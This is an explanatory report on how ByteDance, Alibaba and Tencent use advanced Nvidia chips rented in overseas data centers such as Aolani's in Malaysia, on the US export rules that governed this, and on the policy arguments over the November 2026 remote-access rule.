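# Advanced AI chips in overseas data centers of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

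## How Chinese companies came to use chips they may not import

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, all build artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most capable chips for this work come from the American company Nvidia, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. The three companies have used such chips in data centers outside China, mostly by renting them from local firms that own them. Until recently, US export rules governed who could receive a chip and where, but hardly covered remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network without owning or receiving them. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a license for much of this practice.

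The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover what may leave the United States and what buyers abroad may do with it afterwards. Most figures on the three companies' chips abroad come from press reports with unnamed sources, and those reports mix existing clusters with ones that are only ordered or planned.

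### The three companies

ByteDance runs the video apps Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere. Its research group, Seed, builds the models behind the company's chatbot, Doubao, and its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, sells other businesses access to those models. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), the South China Morning Post reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to raise its yearly spending on Nvidia chips from about $12 billion in 2025 to about $14 billion in 2026. The newspaper attributed the increase to rising demand from the apps, the cloud arm and the language models. The plan depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell the relevant products in China.

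Alibaba owns the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and a large cloud business that rents out computing from data centers in China and abroad. It also develops the Qwen family of AI models. Anyone can download many of the Qwen models and run them on their own machines, but Alibaba offers some of the strongest only through its cloud.

Tencent runs the messaging and payment app WeChat, publishes video games worldwide and has a cloud business. It calls its AI models Hunyuan, or HY for short, and its chatbot Yuanbao.

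ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all have customers outside China, and services respond faster from data centers near their users, so the companies would do some of their computing abroad even without US export rules. The rules give them a stronger reason to do so, because they can access Nvidia's best chips there.

### Chips, clusters and models

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models require, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The relevant chips here are Nvidia's H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, and the newer B200, B300 and GB200, from its Blackwell generation.

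A finished model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text or images, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. The result is a file that an engineer can copy to another machine. Inference means running the trained model to answer users.

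One chip cannot train a large model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least thirteen of them, and training takes several times more memory for intermediate results. Engineers therefore connect many chips into a cluster with a fast network so that they can work on one task. Nvidia puts the H100's direct link to neighboring chips at 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times the speed of the standard connection inside a server, and another network connects the servers. Because training depends on these fast connections, ten thousand chips in one building are usually more useful for it than the same number spread over twenty sites.

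Inference doesn't need a large cluster. A copy of a model fits on one server or a few, so a company can place copies in many cities, close to users. Training can run wherever there is power and a large enough cluster, since no user is waiting for a reply. The same accelerators also run recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts a user sees. TikTok and Alibaba's shops depend on these systems. It is therefore hard to infer much about how chips in a foreign data center are used from their number alone, and much of the later argument depends on how they are used.

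### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a single number by which to sort chips, and the EAR supplies one: total processing performance, or TPP. In its simplest form,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An operation here is one multiplication or one addition, which engineers call a FLOP when the numbers are floating-point. The regulation counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, which gives the same total as a chipmaker's data sheet, where multiplications and additions are counted separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster but less precisely on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels the speed advantage. If the product differs between bit lengths, the regulation uses the highest one.

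Data sheets hold one trap. For the H100 in its most powerful version, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. As the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for users of its computing cluster, explains, the asterisk means "with sparsity": a shortcut that works when enough of the numbers in a table are zero. Without the shortcut the speed is half as high, and the EAR uses this lower figure. So:

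H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

For the B200, Nvidia gives the speed of a server with eight chips, 72,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits without the shortcut, or 9,000 for each chip:

B200: 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 TPP

The specification page *NVIDIA B200*, from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying 4,500 by 8 again gives a TPP of 36,000, about 2.3 times that of an H100. A data center's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, and the November 2026 rule sets its threshold on that total.

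TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out how fast the chip can read data from memory, which often limits inference. It also leaves out how well the network connects chips, so a thousand H100s in separate offices have the same total TPP as a thousand in one cluster.

### Buying, leasing and renting abroad

A Chinese company can use such chips abroad in three ways. In a subsidiary purchase, the company's foreign subsidiary buys the servers. In a dedicated lease, an operator (a company that owns or runs data center servers and rents them out) buys the chips and commits them to one Chinese customer under a multiyear contract. In an hourly rental, the customer rents machines from a pool that the operator offers to everyone. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a page from the rental company Spheron, advertises H100s on demand, billed by the minute with no contract.

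| | Who owns the chips | Who holds the keys to the servers | Who can switch them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary purchase | The Chinese company, through its subsidiary | The subsidiary | The subsidiary; a landlord can cut power to rented space |
| Dedicated lease | The operator, or its lenders | Usually shared: the customer runs the software, the operator the hardware and network | The operator, at the price of breaking its contract |
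| Hourly rental | The operator | The operator, which gives the customer a temporary login | The operator, at any time |

The table shows the usual division of control. In a dedicated lease, the division depends on the contract, and these contracts are rarely made public. The customer commonly receives whole servers and installs its own software on them, so it can use them day to day much as an owner would. The operator keeps physical possession and can always shut the servers down. But an operator with one large customer has borrowed against that customer's payments, so it would be reluctant to do this.

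ByteDance's arrangement with the Malaysian operator Aolani looks like a dedicated lease. As of March 2026, it covered a planned cluster worth more than $2.5 billion. That is about 25 times the value of Aolani's previous hardware, which TechRepublic, citing the news site Tom's Hardware, put at about $100 million. A firm of that size would be unlikely to expand so much without a committed customer.

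A data center operator can switch off a customer's machines but may not be able to see what they are doing. The H100 and its successors offer confidential computing, which Nvidia says isolates a customer's entire workload inside the hardware. If the customer turns this feature on, the operator cannot read the workload. Even without it, an operator that hands over whole servers may have little idea whether they are training a language model or ranking videos.

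### The law before November 2026

The restrictions of October 2022 targeted shipments to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to overseas purchases by Chinese companies in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Sellers now needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if that company, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its corporate group), had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the Export Administration Regulations' list of arms-embargoed countries. The list includes China, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Supplying these chips to a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore required a license.

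Exporters could apply for a license, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications for Chinese buyers under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. In January 2026, the agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were exported from the United States to users located in China and met other conditions. The H200 is within both limits, but the B200 exceeds them, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory speed of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

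The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, even for the H200. An application to send H200s to ByteDance in Beijing therefore stood a better chance than one to send them to its subsidiary in Singapore. ByteDance could not count on getting Blackwell chips in either place, which left renting as the way to use advanced chips.

This route was open because of a letter from January 2009, more than a decade before there were export rules for AI chips. An unnamed company had asked the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security whether the Export Administration Regulations applied to firms that let customers run programs on their computers over the internet. The agency answered that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer and so provides a service, which the regulations did not cover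 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). It therefore also concluded that providers did not become exporters of the results customers took away and had no duty to ask about customers' nationality.

Under the letter, sending the customer controlled software or non-public manuals still counted as an export. A US provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. If a computer had been exported under a license that restricted who could use it, those restrictions could continue to bind the provider, even though the service itself was outside the EAR. BIS could therefore restrict remote use by setting conditions on hardware exports, as it did in the January 2026 policy. An exporter applying to send H200s to China had to list the remote users in China and several other countries,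 and the recipient had to screen out unauthorized users.

Alongside the 2009 letter, lawyers often cite the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which found that no export of software takes place when customers use a program on a server without downloading it. The opinion confirmed the earlier reasoning and extended it to software, but did not concern chips. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes from the two opinions that US export controls did not bar a data center from serving customers in countries where shipping its machines would have required a license.

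In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that suppliers might need a license to provide chips to an operator if they knew that the operator would use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in China and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered operators that already had the chips and used them for such training, and Americans who supported it. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company may not avoid it by choosing not to investigate. The statement did not restrict ordinary commercial training, so an operator whose customer was building a shopping assistant had no reason to apply for a license.

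### One company, three contracts

A hypothetical company, Willow Lake, has its headquarters in Shenzhen and a subsidiary in Singapore. In early 2026 it wants 1,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of 36 million, to train a chatbot in a Malaysian data center.

If the Singapore subsidiary buys the chips, the seller needs a license even though the chips will never leave Malaysia, because the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. BIS will presumably refuse the license.

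Willow Lake goes instead to a Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia, which orders the 1,000 chips in its own name. At that date the EAR required no license to send them to Malaysia for a buyer with no Chinese parent. The operator installs the chips and signs a five-year contract giving Willow Lake the use of all of them. Engineers in Shenzhen send code and training data to Malaysia over the network and get back a trained model. The operator has shipped nothing to Willow Lake, so under the 2009 reasoning it has sold a service. Renting the same chips by the hour would also have counted as a service, but Willow Lake would have been less certain of getting them when it wanted them.

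In all three cases, the same engineers could train the same model on the same racks, but the legal result depended on whose name was on the hardware order.

Under the 2025 statement, the operator would probably also have needed a license if it had known that a Chinese military intelligence service would use the model. In the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to a different country group, the operator would have needed a license to buy the machines, and BIS could have set license conditions on who used them.

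The dedicated lease was the contract most open to challenge because it comes closest to ownership. The EAR treats a change of end user within one country as a transfer that can require a license, and a customer that occupies every chip in a cluster for five years looks much like its end user. Nvidia, however, had no objection to the Aolani deal and considered it consistent with the controls then in force, according to a Tom's Hardware report cited by TechRepublic. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is ambiguous. It describes the old license requirement as covering chips exported or transferred "for" companies with Chinese parents, which could include chips that an operator buys for a Chinese tenant. But it also presents the restriction on remote access as a new control, which suggests that the old requirement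 did not cover such access. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's account of the earlier deployments "contestable".

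## The case for letting Chinese companies compute abroad

Nvidia has defended ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia as something the US government meant to allow. A spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* that the export rules "by design" let companies build and run clouds in countries the controls don't target. The history before November 2026 gives this some support. BIS left the reasoning of its 2009 letter in place when it tightened the rules in 2023 and when it issued its warning in 2025. By 2025 at the latest, the agency knew of the practice and tolerated it for commercial training.

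A week after the new rule took effect, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told CNBC that its purpose was "to close off indirect access", as Stan reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). So defenders of renting can no longer rely on the old rules having permitted it. They have to show that it is good policy, and they base their case on American revenue and software, US control over chips abroad, the companies' foreign customers and the likely reaction of host countries.

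### Who makes the case, and what they earn

Most of the public defense of letting Chinese companies compute abroad comes from parties that make money from it. Nvidia, which sells the chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. An unknown part of that data center revenue came from operators with Chinese tenants.

Aolani, the operator behind the Malaysian cluster, depends on the practice far more. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, a group of investors including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures set it up in late 2023, and it has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani says it "adheres fully to all applicable export control regulations" and that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. Ownership mattered a lot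 under the old rules. Any operator that keeps title to its hardware, including Datasection in Japan, can make the same argument. Opponents answer that a customer with exclusive use of a cluster for years has everything it needs for training without owning the chips.

A financial interest matters where an argument rests on facts that outsiders cannot check, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner can receive its products, directly or through a server maker. The review may be serious, but Nvidia earns money when a partner passes and has not disclosed how many fail.

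### American revenue and American software

The commercial argument is that the United States is better off keeping ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as customers, because they will pay someone for AI computing whatever Washington does. If they rent Nvidia chips, much of the money reaches an American company, and their engineers keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The more of these programs a company has, the more work it takes to switch to another maker's chips. If the companies can't rent Nvidia chips, they will put the same money and effort into Chinese ones, which will improve faster as a result.

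An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that export controls had already given China's market to foreign competitors, and that America could not afford the same mistake "across all of Asia". Winning the business of overseas clouds, the spokesperson said, would bring home "tens of billions of dollars and high paying jobs". In November 2026 the company was still making a similar case: "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide."

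Opponents deny that the revenue depends on Chinese tenants. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that doesn't go to Aolani goes to another buyer and the United States loses nothing. Early market evidence somewhat supports them. After the November rule took effect, Stan reports, sellers put thousands of B300s up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese firms, and Asian data centers began seeking American customers. Yet B300 rental prices had fallen only about 7 percent in a month. That is a smaller drop than one would expect if Chinese demand had been supporting prices, although the rule was only a week old at the time and long contracts take longer to unwind.

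Nvidia's own conduct also weakens its argument. According to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in early November that Nvidia had told operators to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies under new contracts. Five people familiar with the matter described the instruction, which Nvidia's sales staff gave orally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. If the report is right, Nvidia either thought it could find other buyers or hoped that a partial limit would keep Washington from imposing a stricter one.

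The claim that Chinese tenants are hard to replace is much more plausible for a Southeast Asian data center operator than for Nvidia. One Singapore group told the Financial Times that it is hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States and that strict enforcement would certainly hurt business, according to *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The American part of the argument, however, rests on Nvidia's revenue.

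The claim about software depends less on current sales. Opponents reply that Beijing is already building up Chinese chipmakers. It banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers in 2025, which guarantees domestic suppliers customers whether or not ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Defenders can point out that the ban left private companies free to choose, and that these companies still want Nvidia chips. In January 2026, China approved large imports of Nvidia H200 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder. How far Chinese chips could replace the rented ones depends on their supply and performance.

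Some Chinese commentators agree with Nvidia that restrictions could cost it its lead. In November, Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the state newspaper Global Times that the committee makes Nvidia look safer but may lead to "self-imposed restrictions" and a gradual loss of its competitive edge, as Tao and Chi reported in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (2026). Zhang gave no figures to support this prediction.

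### Chips that stay within reach

Defenders can also argue for renting on security grounds. Nvidia's account of its vetting and Aolani's point about ownership both imply that somebody answerable to the United States or a friendly government keeps hold of the hardware. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese companies that want advanced computing will rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or use Chinese-made ones.
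2. The owner of a chip in a Malaysian or Japanese data center is a known company, which needs Nvidia for its next order and must obey a government that wants good relations with Washington. The holder of a smuggled chip is hiding it, and a Chinese chipmaker has no US supplier whose sales of finished AI chips Washington could stop.
3. Therefore the United States can cut off rented computing later if it has reason to, which it cannot do with smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

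Washington had already used such power in 2024, The Decoder reports, when it made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese firms. G42 would otherwise have risked losing its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

Malaysia's response to US chip controls in November 2026 gave the argument more support. On 18 November, the day before the new rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He wanted Washington to clarify the requirements and said Malaysia would pass them on to 117 approved data center projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). When Washington added seven more firms to its Entity List,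 which names organizations that need a license to receive US goods, Malaysia urged operators to cut ties with them (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026).

Private sellers went further than Nvidia, which reportedly set a limit of just under half. They told operators that they would supply no chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese companies, according to two people cited by CNBC. The United States got these restrictions without placing inspectors in Malaysian data centers, because every operator depends on future chip shipments.

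The evidence shows that Washington's power over operators works when Washington uses it, but using it means restricting or ending the access that defenders of renting want to preserve. Their case therefore also depends on the premise that threatening to cut off access gives Washington more leverage than doing so. A company that has built its work around rented Nvidia chips has something to lose, and it has less to lose once the chips are gone. This is a reasonable argument about bargaining, but it requires a US government that would recognize the right moment to act and could act before the damage was done.

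Opponents doubt that last part most. Cutting off a cluster stops the next training run but doesn't affect a finished model, which the customer may already have copied out of the country. Operators also can't always tell what their tenants are training. Defenders might answer that a model becomes outdated quickly and that its owner needs computing power to run and replace it, so the supply of chips still matters after training ends.

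Opponents also deny that chips in foreign data centers stay there. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centers in Southeast Asia. This suggests that chips rented abroad may later be smuggled into China.

In October 2026, a B300 system that sold for about $600,000 on the international market fetched about $2.8 million in China, according to Sputnik's summary of the Financial Times. A defender of overseas leasing can argue that this markup supports the case for it, since few companies would pay more than four times the price, and risk prosecution, for computing they could lawfully lease. That argument holds for ByteDance, which has the money and foreign subsidiaries to lease abroad. It is less convincing for a company that wants to keep its data and models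 in China. The markup also gives anyone with servers in Southeast Asia a reason to resell them in China.

Defenders reply that governments can police diversion without banning lawful tenants. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for US high-performance chips in July 2025, and in November 2026 it was investigating alleged re-exports. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that it was also considering a law that would let the government monitor data centers and how they use such chips. Such a law would strengthen the case for allowing future deployments, but if Malaysia still needed it in late 2026, its oversight of earlier ones was probably thin. Japan, a US treaty ally with well-developed export controls, is likely a safer host in this respect.

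### Customers outside China

The Chinese companies' simplest defense is that they do business abroad. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, The Decoder reports, and has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It runs more than a dozen AI apps, including the chatbot Dola and the video creator Dreamina. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ranked five ByteDance apps among the world's 50 most popular consumer AI products. Alibaba and Tencent also have foreign customers.

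The argument is that if a country lets these companies serve its residents, they need computing nearby, and good AI services need good chips. On this view, denying them the chips effectively shuts them out of the business, even where the host government has no objection. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning made a related appeal to equal treatment. She said she was not aware of the reported Nvidia limit, but that Beijing hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country.

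Opponents accept that the companies have foreign businesses but deny that serving them explains the size and type of the clusters. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that ByteDance wanted the Malaysian cluster partly to meet demand from its global customers and partly for AI research and development outside China. Distance to users is a good reason to put inference in Malaysia, but a weak one for training. ByteDance's foreign business also changed in January 2026, when it gave up control of TikTok's US operations.

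Supporters can reply that a multinational company has engineers abroad as well as customers, and that a team in Singapore building a video generator for foreign users has an ordinary reason to train it nearby. That is a fair point, but serving foreign users justifies chips for inference and recommender systems much better than it justifies a large training cluster. The strength of this defense therefore depends on what share of the chips runs inference and recommender systems.

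### Investment and the choices of host countries

Malaysia has the most visible stake among the host countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts data center and cloud investment at 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. Singapore also earns from data centers abroad, through investors such as K3 Ventures.

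Given these interests, defenders warn that host countries will turn to Chinese suppliers if Washington makes American chips hard to get or dictates who may use them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, made this argument most fully in April 2025. It was objecting to a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have limited most countries to 790 million TPP of advanced chips, equivalent to about 22,000 B200s. The association predicted that customers would move to other suppliers "even if those alternatives are less advanced and secure", and would come to see the United States as unreliable. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

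The argument applies less directly to remote access, because the 2025 rule would have rationed chips for the host countries' own use, whereas a ban on Chinese tenants leaves a Malaysian bank or university free to rent what it likes. The November 2026 rule narrows that difference. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), it also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for licenses for the most advanced chips. Japan is not among the five, so its local buyers have less reason for resentment, but the restriction on remote access still covers Japanese operators with large Chinese tenants.

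The association cited the overseas expansion of Huawei and of Alibaba's cloud business as evidence that foreign rivals were ready to fill the gap. But an operator that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba abroad may be strengthening one of those rivals. That would hurt American cloud companies more than chipmakers, since Alibaba's cloud would at least be running on American hardware.

Opponents mainly argue that the host countries have no other suppliers to turn to. The association itself asked regulators to make a "verifiable assessment" of whether foreign products of similar quality were available in sufficient quantity, and without such products the threat to switch is not credible. So far Malaysia has behaved as though it had little choice. On 1 December 2026 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that the country would accept a US condition under which American companies may export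 the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he mentioned a $15 billion Google project among the investments at stake.

Anwar also said Malaysia would refuse any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and producing chips for their own markets. His refusal covered factories and investment, not Chinese companies' right to rent computing. Defenders can still see it as an early sign of the switch to Chinese suppliers that they fear, because a country that welcomes Chinese chip investment will find it easier to switch once a Chinese product is good enough.

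## The case for closing or licensing that access

In June 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers still needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies were located, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). ByteDance could still rent B200s in Malaysia, though it could not count on being able to buy them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat co-leading a bill on cloud access that month, said China must not "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy" (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026)).

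The argument for restricting access is that US controls exist to limit what Chinese organizations can do with advanced computing, and a rented chip does the same work as an owned one. Controlling shipments alone therefore does not achieve the controls' aim. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the core rationale for restricting cloud access. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the restriction as "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS (2026) acknowledged in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

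In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China proposed in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* that the law treat remote access to chips as "functionally equivalent to an export". The committee would also apply this rule to Western AI models that Chinese companies use over the internet.

### What the controls are for

The preamble to the rule lists military and intelligence dangers: weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Much of what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent train is commercial, so the argument has to show how commercial models could contribute to those dangers. In a June 2026 statement, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws. Beijing could presumably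 order such a company to hand over a model. That is a risk, but Moolenaar gave no example of this happening with a model trained abroad.

Supporters of closing the access also want, more broadly, to keep Chinese AI behind American AI. They argue that rented chips let Chinese developers match American models sooner and take customers from the companies that paid to develop those models. They therefore see any strong Chinese model as a loss, whatever it is used for.

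The broader aim fits poorly with the administration's other policies. Since January 2026 it has been willing to license H200s for use inside China, and the House Select Committee on China cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese firms that way. The administration's November rule restricts remote use of H200s too, so it can't fully justify the difference by pointing out that Blackwell chips are a generation ahead. The committee is more consistent, since it also wants Congress to limit the H200 sales.

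### Whether a tenant is as free as an owner

The computations for training a model are the same whether the chip is rented or owned. Tan considers cloud computing more than sufficient for training frontier models, analyzing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs. It is insufficient where the chip has to be on site, as in an autonomous weapon or a system for split-second battlefield decisions. Even then, the limit applies to running the model, because an engineer can train it on rented chips and copy it to other hardware that is powerful enough to run it.

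Renting chips is less secure than owning them, because the operator can end the service and the renter can't take the chips home. But according to Tan, much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. That probably covers most of the time a chip is worth using for frontier training.

A tenant also has less privacy. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. Tan also notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad, and thinks this is the most likely reason Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. Confidential computing reduces the exposure, but the tenant still depends on somebody else's building and staff. A weapons laboratory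 has much more to lose than a company training a shopping assistant, so it would have good reason to keep secret designs off rented machines.

Renting chips is therefore most like owning them for commercial training, and least like it for the secret military work that the preamble gives as the reason for acting. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, since some public institutions have rented anyway. Tan counts at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 piece in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, reports that Shenzhen University used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and that this became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

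The control on shipments weakened the three companies' position, even if it didn't deny them the computing, so the conclusion that it "misses its aim" is also a little too strong. Without the control, the companies could have bought Blackwell chips and installed them in China, where no foreign government could switch them off.

### Whether to act now

Mike Lawler, the Republican sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to data centers both abroad and in the United States. Even someone who agrees with Lawler might prefer to hold the restriction in reserve, as the defenders of renting would. Tan adds that Washington can use it only once, which is a reason not to use it too early.

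Beijing could also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on rare earth exports, partly in response to US tariffs. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. According to Tan, China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

Supporters of closing the access reply that it would give Washington more to bargain with. Permission to import an older chip is worth little to Beijing while Chinese companies can rent a B200 in Malaysia, but it would become valuable if they could no longer rent such chips abroad. They and the defenders, who claim that a dependent customer gives Washington leverage, may both be right, because a threat to close the access is strongest before Washington carries it out, and Washington can bargain with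 an offer to ease the restrictions only after that.

A more urgent argument, made by the American AI developer Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, is that AI systems may soon be able to build better AI systems without human help, and that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes this argument but treats whether the effects would be decisive or gradual as an open question. If the first country to reach that point gains a decisive advantage, holding the restriction in reserve is a mistake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting their access, just as Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing restrictions.

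Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would raise the US advantage over the computing power Chinese firms can use from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. But that scenario also assumes that smuggling stops and the H200 licenses are withdrawn, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of renting.

### Licensing instead of closing

Another group of analysts would let Chinese companies rent chips under conditions. Their proposals go back to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the US government should make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Egan and Heim saw this as a way to close gaps in the export controls, warn the government of sudden advances in AI, and control access more precisely than restrictions on chip sales do. A provider can limit how many chips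 a customer uses, for how long and for what, whereas a seller has little say over a chip after delivery.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed four jobs for cloud companies, which *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes as securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. The Biden administration took up part of the idea in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips by country but was later abandoned. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that the rule listed a new "red flag" for cloud companies that helped a business with a Chinese parent train a model whose weights the rule controlled.

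Egan and Heim also wanted the government to set an adjustable computing threshold so that the scheme would catch high-risk development of frontier models. Later proposals specify what should happen above such a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log what large customers use, refuse to serve unverified customers above a set amount of computing, and open their records to inspectors. Tan suggests that BIS examine license applications only for clusters larger than frontier training requires, and that providers audit any customer whose use passes a threshold. Tan's approach would not affect video streaming, storage and other ordinary cloud services.

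Some people support these checks mainly as a way to get information. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the amount at the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100 chips. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end, if press reports are accurate, but such a wide range shows how little anyone outside the companies knows. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs to know what cloud companies are doing even if it doesn't want to obstruct them.

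Rhodium examines a different arrangement, in which Washington directs Chinese demand to large American cloud companies. That would give US authorities a better view of the customers and keep the rental income with American companies. But it would also reduce the US advantage in computing, which would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to five or three times by 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

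The November 2026 rule adopts much of the licensing camp's approach. It has a size threshold, BIS will consider applications case by case, and commercial recommender systems are exempt because the agency thinks they don't pose the same threat. But the threshold of 12 million TPP is far below the frontier scale Tan has in mind. It corresponds to about 333 B200s, less than one percent of the 36,000 planned for ByteDance in Malaysia. Whether the rule licenses access or closes it will therefore depend on how many applications BIS approves.

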